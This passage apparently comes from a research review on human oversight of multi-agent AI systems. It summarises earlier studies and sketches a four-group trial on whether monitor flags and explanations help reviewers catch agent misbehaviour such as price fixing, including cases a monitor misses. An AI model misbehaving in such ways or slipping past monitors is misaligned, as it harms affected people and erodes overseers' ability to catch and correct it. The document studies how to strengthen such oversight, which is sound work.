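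The ratings don't show which it was. Wang and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately participants found the faults, though they plan to. They also did not test the flowchart, the scores and the reasons separately, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed. The study had eight participants, who had 20 minutes per session, and is best seen as an early check on whether people like the design.

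Of these studies, only XAGEN's had people review the work of a group of agents. Orner and colleagues' experiments with Diplomacy and the robbery game also involved several agents, but they measured whether explanations changed people's choices and self-rated understanding, not whether people caught misbehaviour. In the Hugging Face investigation, people checked AI-written reports on a very large group of agents, but no second team worked without the reports for comparison. None of this work compares people who review multi-agent transcripts with no aid, with a flag, and with both a flag and an explanation.

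A trial could make that comparison by assigning reviewers at random to four groups:

- The first group receives only the transcripts.
- The second also receives the monitor's flags.
- The third receives the flags and the oversight agent's explanations.
- The fourth receives the flags and dummy explanations that contain no useful information.

All four groups would judge the same transcripts. These should include false alerts and real cases that the monitor missed, because a reviewer who trusts the monitor may overlook misbehaviour it did not flag. Some of the real explanations should also be wrong, to test whether reviewers notice. The researchers would record every miss, every wrong stop and the time taken, and weight each by how much it would matter in the decision that reviewers would face in practice. A simple count of correct answers would give a missed case of price fixing the same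 weight as an unnecessary phone call to a shop.

Such a trial would need about 290 decisions from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 percent between two groups. It would need more if each person made several decisions, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. At half an hour per transcript, four groups would spend at least 580 hours in total, about seven times as long as it took to label Who&When.
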